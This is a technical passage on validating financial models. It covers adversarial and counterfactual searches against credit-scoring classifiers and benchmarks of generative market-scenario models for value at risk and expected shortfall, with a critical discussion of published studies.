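Most of these searches solve the nearest-input problem, and a model with one variable shows how it works. Suppose a model uses only the debt-to-income ratio *x*, which is an applicant's monthly debt payments divided by monthly income. It computes a score *z* and converts it into a probability of default *p*:

*z = −2 + 3x, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))*

The lender rejects anyone whose default probability is above 20%. An applicant with a ratio of 0.10 has a score of −1.7 and a default probability of about 15%, so the lender approves the loan. The probability reaches 20% when the score *z* is ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.386, which corresponds to a ratio of about 0.205. The smallest change that turns this approval into a rejection is therefore an increase of about 0.105 in the ratio.

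A plausibility constraint keeps the debt-to-income ratio consistent with the applicant's income and debt payments. If the applicant earns $4,000 a month and pays $400 on debts, raising the ratio to 0.205 requires raising the payments to about $818 or lowering the income to about $1,955. A search that changed only the ratio would produce an inconsistent application.

As with the flipped German loans, a plausible change that crosses the boundary is not necessarily a failure, because the search gives no evidence that the model was wrong to raise its estimate from 15% to 20%. A small distance to the boundary doesn't show an error either. Applicants with ratios of 0.204 and 0.206 get different decisions although their probabilities differ by only 0.1 percentage points, but any lender with a fixed cut-off accepts such differences.

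A large distance can be misleading too. If the coefficient on debt were 0.3 instead of 3, the model would reject the same applicant only if their debt payments were more than twice their income. This model looks far more stable by distance alone, but only because it gives debt very little weight.

Crossing the approval threshold is easier to call a failure when the changed figure is a lie. Someone with a true ratio of 0.25 has a default probability of 22%, and the lender should reject them. If they report 0.20, the model's estimate falls to 19.8% and they get the loan. Their finances haven't changed, so it is reasonable to assume that the correct decision hasn't either. However, even a perfectly calibrated model would approve this application, so the remedy may be to verify incomes rather than rebuild the model.

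### Relabelled loans from Nationwide

Bueff, Cytryński and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning interpretability for a stress scenario generation in credit scoring*, studied 61,239 unsecured personal loans from Nationwide Building Society, a British lender that employed some of the authors. The loans dated from June 2014 to July 2015, and 6.8% had defaulted. They compared logistic regression, which adds up weighted features as in the example above, with stochastic gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The two models performed almost equally on unaltered data, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.82.

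Bueff and colleagues imitated a downturn by relabelling some repaid loans as defaults. For each loan, a program found the five most similar loans and calculated the share that had defaulted, giving closer neighbours more weight. It relabelled a repaid loan if this share fell within a chosen middle range. For example, a repaid loan with two defaulters among five equally distant neighbours has a share of 0.4, which is inside even the narrowest range, 0.25 to 0.75. A wider range, 0.06 to 0.94, raised the default rate to 20% in one test set and 19% in another, which contained only the latest loans.

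Both models' AUCs fell as the default rate rose, with the steepest drop at the first increase. Logistic regression's fell more, so the paper concludes that boosting is more robust. But part of the fall comes from the method itself. Relabelling creates defaulters whose applications look like those of people who repaid, which makes the two groups harder for any model to separate.

The result also differs from what Bueff and colleagues say happens in real downturns, when logistic models usually keep ranking borrowers well but their probabilities become inaccurate. In the one-variable example, a recession that raised the constant from −2 to −1 would increase the first applicant's default probability from 15% to 33% without changing the ranking of applicants, so it would not affect AUC. Bueff and colleagues say their method is not stress testing, because it "does not capture the dynamic behaviour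 of the economic cycle". They had only 14 months of loans, too few to model how defaults move with the economy.

They also ran a genetic search for counterfactual examples. It gives each candidate *c* a fitness of

*[the decision changes] + (1 − d) − [c is identical to x]*

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not, and the distance *d* lies between 0 and 1. A candidate that flips the decision at a distance of 0.1 scores 1.9. A closer one, at 0.01, that leaves the decision unchanged scores 0.99, and an exact copy scores 0. The search therefore prefers candidates that flip the decision, and among those it prefers the closest.

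Bueff and colleagues combined the distances into a robustness score, where a higher number is supposed to mean that decisions are harder to flip. When the search could change only one variable at a time, boosting scored higher than logistic regression on 49 of the 50 variables. Splitting one variable into two ranges gave the boosting model scores of 11.1 and 13.5, while splitting it into three gave 11.3, 15.8 and 5.3. The 5.3 indicates a possible weak spot among the highest values that was not visible with two ranges. A validator could check real outcomes in that range.

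These scores need careful interpretation. The single-variable scores run from 4.6 to 12.3, so they can't be averages of distances between 0 and 1. The formula given for a group of applicants adds up the distances of all the counterfactuals found for each applicant instead of averaging them. A model could then get a high robustness score because the search found many ways to flip its decisions, even though that would make it less robust.

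Another oddity probably comes from how missing values are coded in the data. For seven variables, the middle of three ranges runs from roughly −660,000 to −320,000, and all seven have a score of exactly zero. Most likely, a number near −1,000,000 stands for "missing" and no borrower has a value in the middle range. Under the paper's rule, a score of zero means extreme fragility, but here it probably means that there were no borrowers to test.

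In the last experiment, Bueff and colleagues combined the two methods. They trained boosting models on data with default rates of 12% and 18%, then searched for counterfactuals starting from the original loans. Most scores barely changed, which suggests that the decision boundary stayed in much the same place. This does not show that the models would estimate defaults correctly in a recession.

### PermuteAttack and a system in industrial use

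Hashemi and Fathi, who worked at the Royal Bank of Canada and its research institute Borealis AI, had published PermuteAttack two years earlier. They state that their views are not the bank's, and they tested a German loan model built on public data, not one of the bank's own models. When the search stalls, the program gradually relaxes its penalties on large or numerous changes. A search that can loosen its limits this way will rarely fail, which helps explain how it flipped the decision for every test applicant.

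They then barred the program from changing the three most influential fields, which were the status of the applicant's current account, the purpose of the loan and the credit history. This made the model harder to manipulate, as the program needed 3.7 changes on average instead of 2.35. But the program could still change the decision by altering a combination of the remaining fields.

Also in 2020, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues published *Search-based adversarial testing and improvement of constrained credit scoring systems*. According to *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021), their method applied a genetic search to an industrial credit scoring system, respected constraints on the data and needed no access to the model's inner workings. It depended on tuning and expert knowledge specific to that system.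 *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the same research group, draws on that work to explain that applicants can influence some of a credit model's inputs, but the lender calculates many others from them before the model runs. A tester who edits the final inputs directly may create a combination that the lender's software could never produce.

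### How constraints change the success rate

The 2021 study measured the effect of such constraints on public data from Lending Club, an American company that matched borrowers with investors online. It trained a neural network and a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) to predict which loans the company would charge off, meaning give up on collecting. Both had an AUC of 0.72. The researchers wrote down upper and lower limits for the features, fixed 19 features that Lending Club itself controlled, and specified ten relationships between features. One of these is the standard formula for the monthly instalment *I* on a loan of amount *L* at monthly interest rate *R* over *T* months:

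*I = L × R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)*

A $10,000 loan at 1% interest a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of $332. If a search cuts the loan to $9,000 but leaves the instalment at $332, the application is impossible, because the instalment should be $299.

The simplest method tested, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves the features a small step in the direction that most increases the model's error. It ignores relationships between features. A second version subtracts penalties from that error for broken constraints, such as a penalty equal to the gap between the stated instalment and the correct one. The third method is a genetic search with three separate goals: to lower the predicted risk, keep the change small and bring the penalties to zero. It starts from copies of the real application, because those already satisfy every constraint.

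The table shows how often each method made the model accept a loan from the charged-off class, out of 4,000 starting cases.

| Model | Search method | Success ignoring constraints | Success meeting all constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Gradient descent | 22.2% | 0% |
| Neural network | Gradient descent with penalties | 22.0% | 9.9% |
| Neural network | Genetic search with three goals | 99.9% | 97.5% |
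| Random forest | Tree attack without constraints | 11.9% | 0% |
| Random forest | Genetic search with three goals | 61.8% | 41.5% |

The two methods that ignored the constraints had no successes once the constraints were enforced. Simonetto and colleagues also used mathematical software to adjust the altered applications until they met the constraints, but none of them still fooled the network. The genetic search, which took the constraints into account from the start, succeeded almost every time against the same network. A validator who generated cases with ordinary gradient descent and then filtered out the impossible ones would have reported no failures, because the search was too weak to find them.

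The success rates depend partly on how many rounds the search runs. The genetic search flipped 95.5% of cases after 50 rounds and 98.5% after 200. The rates also rest on the assumption that a borrower who defaulted would have defaulted on the altered loan too. That may be false if the search reduces the loan amount, because smaller instalments are easier to pay.

Still, running the same search on several models can reveal differences that AUC on ordinary data does not. The network and the forest ranked borrowers equally well, but the network was more than twice as easy to manipulate. The 2023 study found the same among three neural networks designed for tabular data, with AUCs between 0.714 and 0.719. The networks correctly classified 67% to 71% of risky Lending Club loans before any attack, but only 13.5%, 6.6% and 0.1% under the study's strongest attack, which respected the constraints.

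### Four attacks on the same lending models

A lender also does not know which kind of manipulation to expect. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, posted in September 2026) tested whether a defence against one attack works against others. The experiments used 396,030 Lending Club loans and three models: logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer (the type of network behind language models, adapted to tables). The attacks could change only income, debt-to-income ratio, the balance and utilisation of revolving credit, and in some cases the loan's purpose and the applicant's zip code.

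The one-variable model shows how the four attacks differ for the applicant whose true ratio is 0.25, assuming the ratio can range from 0 to 1. The fast gradient sign method lowers the reported ratio to 0.15 in one jump of the maximum permitted size, here 0.1. Projected gradient descent takes up to 40 steps of 0.01 but may not end more than 0.1 from the start, so it also stops at 0.15. These two attacks gave identical results for logistic regression in the study because the best direction never changes in that model. DeepFool estimates where the boundary lies and moves the ratio just past it, to about 0.203. Salt-and-pepper noise sets randomly chosen values to their minimum or maximum and swaps some categories, so it resembles bad data more than deliberate fraud.

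Without any defence, the transformer caught 75.9% of defaulters on unaltered data. That fell to 65.6% under the two gradient attacks and 50.5% under DeepFool, which let through about 3,100 more defaulters in an average test set of about 62,600 loans. DeepFool affected the neural network less, reducing the share of defaulters it caught from 77.3% to 75.1%. Restricting the attacks to features that applicants might influence made the attacks much weaker. In a preliminary test without this restriction, gradient descent reduced AUC from 0.90 to 0.74. In the main experiment, which applied the restriction, no AUC fell below 0.85.

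These figures may not carry over to other lenders. An AUC of 0.90 is far above the 0.72 in the 2021 study, which warns that most prepared versions of the Lending Club data contain information that reveals the outcome. The zip code may be an example, though the evidence is only circumstantial. Salt-and-pepper noise, which can change the zip code, reduced AUC by more than 0.04 on Lending Club loans. When Niewzwaag and colleagues repeated the whole experiment on loans from Prosper, another American online lender, they used the applicant's state instead of the zip code, and the same noise reduced AUC by less than 0.01.

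The Prosper results are probably the better guide to ordinary credit data, even though the test sets had only about 3,900 loans. AUC on unaltered loans was 0.70 to 0.71, close to the 2021 figure for Lending Club. The neural network's AUC fell from 0.698 to 0.588 under the fast gradient sign method and to 0.545 under DeepFool, which is not much better than chance.

### Retraining on the cases found

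When a search finds altered applications that the model misjudges, the natural next step is to add them to the training data, labelled with their original outcomes, and retrain the model. Niewzwaag and colleagues retrained on a mixture of 80% unaltered and 20% altered loans. The table shows the share of Lending Club defaulters that the transformer identified after each kind of training.

| Altered loans used in training | Unaltered test | Fast gradient sign test | DeepFool test | Salt-and-pepper test |
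|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9% | 65.6% | 50.5% | 73.9% |
| Fast gradient sign | 68.4% | 94.4% | 64.6% | 66.4% |
| DeepFool | 72.2% | 71.1% | 70.7% | 70.6% |
| Salt-and-pepper | 72.5% | 62.5% | 46.7% | 70.3% |
| Mixture of attacks | 75.0% | 95.4% | 75.6% | 72.8% |

Training on one attack protected models unevenly against the others, and training on salt-and-pepper noise made the transformer slightly more vulnerable to DeepFool. Training on the mixture of attacks worked best overall. On the Prosper data, it again gave the most balanced protection, although models trained on a single gradient attack did better against gradient attacks.

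The 94% and 95% figures look too good because the retrained transformer caught more defaulters when they manipulated their applications than when they told the truth. Its AUC rose to 0.98 under attack, compared with about 0.90 on unaltered loans. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the attack shifts features by a fixed amount, and the model learns to recognise this shift.

For each model, the share of good borrowers classified correctly was the same with and without the gradient attacks, which implies that the attacks altered only loans that later defaulted. This may explain why recognising the shift was so valuable, since any sign of manipulation was also a sign of default. In real lending, some people who will repay also exaggerate their incomes, so manipulation would be much weaker evidence of default. A fairer test would alter applications from both borrowers who repay and borrowers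 who default.

The study reports little or no loss of performance on unaltered data, which is true of AUC but not of every measure. After training with the fast gradient sign method, the transformer's accuracy on unaltered loans rose from 82.4% to 84.6%, but the share of defaulters it caught fell from 75.9% to 68.4%. The model had become more lenient, which can raise accuracy when most borrowers repay. Since AUC barely moved, a lender that noticed the problem could probably correct it by choosing a new cut-off.

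In the older constrained tests, the benefit of retraining also depended on the model. In the 2021 study, retraining on cases from the genetic search cut that search's success rate from 41.5% to 3.9% against the random forest, but only from 97.5% to 85.2% against the neural network. Retraining the network on cases from the weaker gradient method lowered the rate only to 94.9%. These tests were deliberately hard, because the attacker could make changes four times as large as those used in retraining.

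Another defense added features that recorded whether exactly one of two existing values was above average. An attacker who changed either value then had to keep the added feature consistent. This reduced the attack success rate against the network to 80.4%, or to about 77% when combined with retraining. Against the forest, the success rate with both defenses was 0.8%.

In the 2023 study, Simonetto and colleagues trained their networks from scratch with altered cases that did not have to meet the constraints, because such cases take less computation to produce. Two of the three networks then classified 66% and 71% of risky loans correctly under the strongest attack, up from 0.1% and 13.5%. The third rose only from 6.6% to 14.7%. Impossible applications can evidently be useful for training, even though they are poor evidence of a failure.

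### Applications that nobody would submit

A sceptical risk manager could dismiss much of this work by arguing that no applicant would submit the altered applications. The failure of the unconstrained methods in the 2021 study supports that view, and restricting which features can change is not enough to answer it. Niewzwaag and colleagues allowed income and the debt-to-income ratio to change together, but a false income should also change the ratio in a predictable way. They allowed each variable to change by up to a tenth of its range, and the raw data include an income of $8.7 million. Even if their filter for implausible values had removed every income above $500,000, the limit would still be about $50,000, against a median income of $64,000. They call their attacks "stylised approximations" and say that these do not fully represent applicants' incentives or lenders' checks.

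The objection is weaker against the constrained searches. Their altered applications met every written constraint and still flipped the random forest's decision in 41.5% of cases and the neural network's in 97.5%. Anyone who wants to rule those cases out would have to identify a missing constraint, and could then add it and rerun the search. An application can meet every constraint without the lie being worth telling, so the search should also account for what each change would cost the applicant.

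Suppose an applicant earns $4,000 a month and pays $1,000 on debts, a ratio of 0.25, which the example model rejects. The applicant could qualify by hiding about $182 of monthly payments or overstating monthly income by about $890. Hiding payments is the smaller change, so a search based on distance would choose it. But if the lender gets debt payments from a credit bureau and accepts stated income without proof, hiding payments is hard and overstating income is easy. The search should therefore minimise the applicant's cost of making the change instead of the distance, and ignore any change that costs more than the loan is worth to the applicant.

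Simonetto and colleagues describe an early version of this idea, which Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues published in 2018. It represents possible applications as points in a network, where each link is a feasible change with a cost, so the lowest-cost route to an approval is the lowest-cost successful manipulation. Simonetto and colleagues say the method was slow and worked only for linear models. A genetic search could use cost as one of its goals with any model, but somebody would have to estimate the costs. None of these studies compared its altered applications with ones that real applicants had falsified.

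An applicant's knowledge also matters, because gradient attacks require access to the model's internals, which a validator has and an ordinary applicant does not. The 2023 study sets out ten scenarios, ranging from full access to the model and its training data to no access and no knowledge of the constraints. The full-access search gives a validator a useful worst case, but it will overstate what most applicants could do alone.

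How serious a finding is also depends on the lender's own controls. If overstating income flips a decision, the finding is serious at a lender that accepts stated incomes without checking them, but minor at one that verifies them with employers. A lender that drops an income check should therefore repeat the search, even if the model has not changed.

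## Benchmarks of generated market losses

A credit model scores one application at a time, but a trading strategy or a portfolio loss model responds to whole paths of prices. To test one, a risk manager needs a market generator to simulate a market. The tester draws perhaps 1,000 paths of returns, runs the strategy on each and records the profit or loss. The worst 50 results give a 95% value at risk and an expected shortfall, which the tester compares with a reference.

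A bank that trusts its generator can check its risk model against the generated losses. Most researchers instead test the generator itself, measuring its error against a simulated or historical market. Their results matter to the bank because it can't use a generator that misjudges value at risk by 10% to detect a 5% error in its risk model.

### Measuring the error

Relative tail error averages the proportional errors in value at risk and expected shortfall over *J* strategies:

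*error = (1/2J) × Σ ( |VaR′ − VaR| / |VaR| + |ES′ − ES| / |ES| )*

The primes mark the generated figures. If a strategy's true value at risk is 2% and its true expected shortfall is 3%, a generator that gives 1.8% and 2.4% is off by 10% and 20%, so its relative tail error is 15%. The measure treats overestimates and underestimates alike, although underestimates are more dangerous for a bank.

The Kupiec test, which Paul Kupiec published in 1995, is a formal version of backtesting. If *x* of *n* results are worse than value at risk, and the model says the probability is *α*, the test computes

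*LR = 2x ln(x / nα) + 2(n − x) ln((n − x) / n(1 − α))*

*LR* is zero when the observed rate equals *α*. At the usual 5% significance level, the test rejects the model if *LR* is above 3.84. Over 250 trading days, losses should exceed a 95% value at risk 12 or 13 times. A model passes with 7 to 19 such losses and fails with 20, where *LR* is 4.04. The test is lenient, since a model whose true rate is 7% instead of 5% would pass about two-thirds of the time.

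### Training on the losses of trading strategies

Ordinary generators learn to match the data as a whole, so they give the tail little weight. Tail-GAN, which Cont, Cucuringu, Xu and colleagues posted in 2022 and published in *Management Science* in 2025, was an early attempt to train a generator directly on tail risk. It runs a fixed set of benchmark strategies on the generated paths, computes value at risk and expected shortfall for each strategy, and adjusts the generator until those figures fit the strategies' profits and losses on real data.

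This requires a scoring rule, a penalty that is lowest on average when the risk figures are right. One for value at risk is easy to write. Let *v* be the generated 95% value at risk, expressed as a negative return, and *x* a real result. The penalty is 0.95 × (*v* − *x*) if the result is below *v*, and 0.05 × (*x* − *v*) if it is above. With *v* at −2%, a result of −5% gives a penalty of 2.85 and a result of +1% gives 0.15. Lowering *v* reduces the penalty for results below it and increases the penalty for results above it. These effects balance, and the average penalty is lowest, when 5% of real results fall below *v*.

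No such rule exists for expected shortfall alone, but there are rules for the pair. Asadi and Li (2026), in *Generative Adversarial Regression (GAR)*, use one that reduces to

*S = q(v, x) + exp(e/2) × [ max(v − x, 0)/α + e − v − 2 ]*

where *q* is the penalty for value at risk, *e* is the generated expected shortfall and *α* is 0.05. Setting the average slope in *e* to zero gives *e* = *v* − (average of max(*v* − *x*, 0))/*α*. If *v* is the true value at risk, that is the average of the worst 5% of results, so the rule rewards the correct expected shortfall.

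Tail-GAN's benchmark strategies include buying and holding, mean reversion (betting that recent moves will reverse) and trend following (betting that they will continue). Asadi and Li object that a generator trained on a fixed list of strategies is reliable only for those strategies, whereas firms keep changing theirs. They also point out that Tail-GAN ignores current market conditions.

The generator takes the last five days of returns as input and produces the next ten. A second network, the adversary, sets the trading strategy. Each day it takes the returns so far as input and divides a fixed total exposure among the stocks, long or short. Training alternates between the two networks. The adversary is trained to find the strategy on which the generator's risk figures score worst, and the generator is then trained to correct those figures. The data were daily returns of nine large American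 companies from June 1984 to August 2025, with 10% set aside for testing.

The table compares three network designs, each trained once on fixed strategies (mean reversion and trend following) and once against the adversary. Lower scores are better.

| Generator | Training | Score on fixed strategies | Score on worst-case strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | Fixed | −3.929 | −3.558 |
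| Recurrent network | Adversary | −3.921 | −3.888 |
| Simple network, all stocks together | Fixed | −3.920 | −1.349 |
| Simple network, all stocks together | Adversary | −3.921 | −3.781 |
| Simple network, one stock at a time | Fixed | −3.922 | 1.233 |
| Simple network, one stock at a time | Adversary | −3.855 | −3.761 |

The three generators trained on fixed strategies performed almost identically on those strategies but very differently on the worst case. A validator who tested only familiar strategies would have had no reason to prefer one generator to another. Adversarial training removed most of the difference with little drawback, but only for the kind of strategy the adversary could choose. It could not choose strategies that used options or changed total exposure.

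The scores have no natural unit, so it is hard to tell how much money the improvement is worth. Asadi and Li also report an easier measure to interpret, the rate at which losses exceed value at risk, for training on fixed strategies. The target rate was 5%. The recurrent network had a rate of 6.6%, and the simple ones had rates of 2.5% and 2.1%. A generator that ignored recent returns greatly overestimated the risk, with a rate of 1.2%. A standard econometric model with changing volatility and correlations (DCC-GARCH) badly underestimated it, with a rate of 14.8%.

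### Generators against resampled history

The simplest benchmark for a generator is historical simulation, which computes value at risk and expected shortfall directly from past profits and losses. Neither historical simulation nor a bootstrap requires a neural network, so a generator needs to outperform both to be worth building.

In *Diachronic Sample Integration*, Zhao, Wong and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with 65 strategies of Tail-GAN's three types. One experiment used five artificial assets whose true risk follows from known formulas. The other used five securities traded on Nasdaq, in 15-minute paths with prices every nine seconds. The generators were trained on data from November 2019 and tested on the first week of December.

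The study's own method addresses an instability in training. A network changes with every training step, and its tail can change a lot because few observations guide it. Zhao and colleagues therefore save copies of the network, called checkpoints, at intervals late in training. Instead of drawing 1,000 paths from one checkpoint, they draw 50 from each of 20 and pool them. Apart from scaling and ordinary sampling error, the average squared error is then

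*b² + σ²/K*

where *b* is the bias that all checkpoints share, *σ* measures how much their errors fluctuate around it, and *K* is the effective number of independent checkpoints. If *b* is 1 and *σ* is 4, one checkpoint has a typical error of √17, or about 4.1. With 19 independent checkpoints the error falls to about 1.4, but no number of checkpoints can bring it below 1. If every checkpoint omits the same kind of crash, the pooled sample will omit it too.

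The table shows the relative tail error at the 5% level, and how often the Kupiec test rejected the estimates in the artificial market.

| Method | Error, artificial assets | Error, Nasdaq securities | Kupiec rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 draws from the true process | 3.1% | n/a | 16% |
| Historical simulation | 3.4% | 11.4% | 17% |
| Tail-GAN | 5.1% | 12.1% | 34% |
| Tail-GAN, pooled | 5.0% | 11.9% | not reported |
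| Diffusion model | 7.7% | 22.3% | 54% |
| Diffusion model, pooled | 3.7% | 10.6% | 20% |
| Ordinary GAN | 17.3% | 29.9% | 70% |
| Ordinary GAN, pooled | 16.6% | 28.5% | not reported |

Pooling checkpoints halved the diffusion model's error but barely reduced the other models' errors. The diffusion model's checkpoints made nearly independent errors, so 20 of them were equivalent to about 19 independent checkpoints. Tail-GAN's checkpoints were so alike that 20 were equivalent to only about three, and the ordinary GAN's checkpoints mostly erred in the same direction.

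The pooled diffusion model beat Tail-GAN, which is the result Zhao and colleagues emphasise. Historical simulation did slightly better than the pooled model on the artificial assets and slightly worse on the Nasdaq data, where the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. A bank that only wanted these risk figures for an ordinary week could have used historical simulation instead.

The 16% rejection rate for the true process is higher than expected, since a test at the 5% level should reject a correct model about 5% of the time. This is probably because the test treats value at risk as exact, although it is estimated from only 1,000 draws. If the estimate is then checked against another 1,000 observations, the gap between expected and observed breaches has a standard deviation √2 times what the test assumes, which implies a rejection rate of about 17%. A validator who applies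 the Kupiec test to a generated value at risk should widen the test's limits accordingly. A second test in the study, of value at risk and expected shortfall together, rejected the unpooled diffusion model only 0.06% of the time, so passing it is weak evidence that a model is accurate.

Engel and colleagues tested their optimal transport method, which jumps between cells instead of stretching noise, on a harder artificial market. They work for the simulation company Simudyne, so they have a commercial interest in the results. The market was a Merton jump-diffusion, in which prices make small continuous moves and occasional jumps. They raised its kurtosis from 94 to 1,679 by making the jumps rarer and larger. Kurtosis measures how much rare, extreme moves contribute to the variation, and is 3 for a Gaussian distribution.

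The paper compared generators by tail ratio, which is the share of generated returns beyond a given number of standard deviations divided by the true share, so 1 is ideal. At three standard deviations, the paper's own method scored 0.88 in the mildest market and 0.91 in the most extreme. Between the same two markets, the ratio rose from 1.12 to 4.88 for a flow-matching model, which learns to move noise gradually towards the data, and from 1.32 to 48.7 for a diffusion model. The bootstrap stayed between 1.00 and 1.01 in every market.

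The worst result, a ratio of 311 for a continuous normalizing flow, implies that about half of its returns were beyond three standard deviations. A generator with an error this large has not learned the distribution at all, and a histogram would show the failure.

The artificial market also exaggerates the difficulty. Even in the market's mildest form, each stock makes about eight jumps a year, typically of 13%, and otherwise hardly moves, with a daily standard deviation of 0.006%. In Cetingoz and Lehalle's data on real stocks, the median stock lost more than 2.5% on one day in 20. A continuous network has to stretch its noise most in the gap between tiny moves and large jumps, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism well but is a poor guide to how badly these networks would do on real returns.

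The kurtosis of real returns depends on how the data are cleaned. In Engel and colleagues' sample for 2005 to 2026, it was 34 after they dropped daily moves above 50%, 88 with a limit of 95%, and 263 with a limit of 100%. They chose 95%, partly because stricter limits left too little difference between the generators.

### A fit to 433 American stocks

Cetingoz and Lehalle fitted a generator to daily returns from 2010 to 2021 for 433 members of the S&P 500, and compared its output with returns from January 2022 to May 2024. To stop the generator from concentrating on the largest movements, they extracted 16 common factors, which explained 59% of the variance, and rescaled them to equal variance. They sorted the factors into three groups and trained one GAN for each. They drew the rest of each stock's return independently each day from a heavy-tailed Student-t distribution.

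For single stocks, the generated tails matched the real ones well. The median 99% expected shortfall was 6.8% in the training years, 6.1% in the later period and 6.2% in the generated data. For a portfolio with equal amounts in every stock, the figures were 4.80%, 3.47% and 4.75%. The generator almost exactly matched the portfolio's tail losses in the training years but overstated those in the later period by 37%, because the later period had no crash like that of March 2020. The error was on the safe side only because the crisis happened to fall in the training data rather than the test period.

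The same generator did much worse on a long-short strategy that buys the worst-performing fifth of stocks over the past few days and sells short the best-performing fifth. Cetingoz and Lehalle measured the strategy's Sharpe ratio, which is its average annual return (here without subtracting an interest rate) divided by the standard deviation of that return. They compared the generator with a block bootstrap, which resamples stretches of 63 consecutive days to preserve patterns over time. With a five-day window, the Sharpe ratio was 0.75 in the training data, while the median was 0.70 for the bootstrap and 0.08 for the generator. A fund that relied on the generator would probably have dismissed the strategy, which had a Sharpe ratio of 0.77 in the later period.

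A likely cause is the assumption that stock-specific returns are independent from day to day, which rules out reversals in individual stocks. The later period is too short to be conclusive, since a Sharpe ratio estimated from 29 months has a standard error of about 0.6. The generator and the bootstrap nearly agreed on a version of the strategy that only bought stocks, so a test on ordinary portfolios would not have exposed the problem.

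A real market's true Sharpe ratio is unknown, so Cetingoz and Lehalle used their trained generator as the market instead. They could measure its Sharpe ratios accurately by generating as much data as they liked. They trained a second generator on 12 years of returns from the first and checked whether it recovered the first one's Sharpe ratios.

| Window | True Sharpe ratio | Block bootstrap | Second generator |
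|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.45 | 0.61 | 1.06 |
| 5 days | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 13 days | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| 21 days | 0.07 | 0.37 | −0.25 |
| 41 days | −0.19 | −0.03 | −0.52 |

The paper concludes that this class of generator should probably not be used for windows longer than a month, but can recover patterns over shorter ones. The table supports that only in part. The second generator was much better than the bootstrap at 13 days, but worse at one and five days. It was also trained on a single 12-year sample. By the paper's own calculation, a Sharpe ratio estimated from 12 years of data has a standard error of about 0.3, and reducing this to 0.1 takes 120 years of data. Repeating the exercise on many samples would show which differences are due to chance.

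Cetingoz and Lehalle present the test as a way to detect bad generators rather than to approve good ones. A generator that cannot learn its own output is unlikely to learn a real market. One that passes may still be wrong about the real market, because the generator and the copy trained on its output can share the same error.

### Agreement with insurers' approved models

An insurer could also compare a generator with risk models that regulators have already approved. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to cover a loss that would be exceeded in only one year in 200, the 99.5% value at risk over one year. The European insurance regulator, EIOPA, regularly asks insurers to run their approved models on the same artificial portfolios. In *Scenario Generation for Market Risk Models Using Generative Neural Networks*, Flaig and Junike (2022) trained a GAN on 46 risk factors, including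 interest rates, credit spreads and share indices. They generated 50,000 one-year scenarios and compared the results with those of 21 insurers at the end of 2019. Flaig worked for the reinsurer Deutsche Rückversicherung, which funded the research.

The GAN's value at risk was within the range of the insurers' models for all 22 portfolios. It was also within their range for most individual risk factors, but the GAN produced more severe falls in short-term interest rates than the insurers' models did, because rates had dropped sharply during the training period. Results were fairly stable when Flaig and Junike retrained the network from different random starting points.

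EIOPA published the 10th and 90th percentiles of the insurers' results. Flaig and Junike extended these to the 1st and 99th by assuming a normal distribution, which made the range a generous 1.8 times as wide. Agreement with the insurers' models also doesn't show that the GAN is accurate. It learned from 4,330 overlapping annual returns from less than 18 years of history, which is very little evidence about a loss expected once in 200 years. The insurers' models have much the same history to learn from, so they may have the same gaps. Flaig and Junike note that regulators want approved models to give comparable results, which makes agreement useful for getting a model approved even if all the models are wrong.

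### Training before a crisis and testing through it

All the successes so far come from reproducing the distribution the generator was trained on or one close to it. Engel and colleagues' method did poorly on a much harder test. They trained on S&P 500 stocks from 1962 to 2004 and tested on 2005 to 2026, a period that includes the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic crash. Across the eight methods, the average error in expected shortfall at the 1% level ranged from 38% to 82%.

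The bootstrap, which reproduces the training data exactly, and the optimal transport method both had an error of 51%. The bootstrap produced 38% as many moves beyond three standard deviations as the later period contained, so copying the training data more closely would not have helped. The diffusion model had the smallest average error, but its results varied widely between runs. Its surplus of extreme moves may also have offset the missing crises by luck.

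Some of the gap may arise because Engel and colleagues set a stock's returns to zero whenever it was outside the index. A company that joined in 1995 could have 33 years of zeros in the training data, which would make extreme moves look rarer than they were. Repeating the test on stocks with complete histories would show how much of the error comes from the change in markets.

Flaig and Junike's generator, a GAN trained on data ending in December 2019, did better in 2020. EIOPA had checked whether the insurers' models covered each portfolio's worst one-year return up to September 2020, which for most portfolios occurred during the pandemic. A model met the standard if it assigned a probability above 0.5% to a loss at least that bad. The GAN met it for every portfolio. For one that combined assets and liabilities, the worst return was a loss of 58%, and the GAN assigned a probability of 3.5%,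 or about once in 29 years, to a loss at least that large.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The standard sets only a minimum, so a generator that greatly exaggerated losses would also pass. The training data began in 2002 and included the 2008 crisis, when share prices collapsed as credit spreads rose. To pass, the generator only had to produce another large loss of the same kind.

Retraining reduces the delay before a generator reflects a change. In another experiment, Engel and colleagues retrained every generator annually from 2005 to 2026 and used its scenarios to choose portfolios with equal amounts bought and sold short. Their method had the best Sharpe ratio, 0.70 against 0.40 for the next-best generator, and its largest fall from a peak was 2.6%. But it earned only 0.95% a year, and a Sharpe ratio from about 21 years has a standard error of roughly 0.2, so the lead could be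 chance. The backtest also excluded the bootstrap because its scenarios led to a portfolio with no positions, although that is a sensible result when the aim is to minimise tail losses. A good return also doesn't show that the predicted losses were accurate. Testing that would require comparing each month's expected shortfall with the returns that followed.

Conditional generators can react faster, because inputs such as the last five days of returns, which Asadi and Li use, reflect a rise in volatility almost at once. This helps once a crisis has begun, but preparing for one beforehand requires the user to choose which market environment to simulate. The method proposed in Lu and Sester's *Generative Model for Financial Time Series Trained with MMD* (2024) also requires this choice. It adjusts the noise that enters the generator so that the output suits a different market environment, which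 they say takes very little data.

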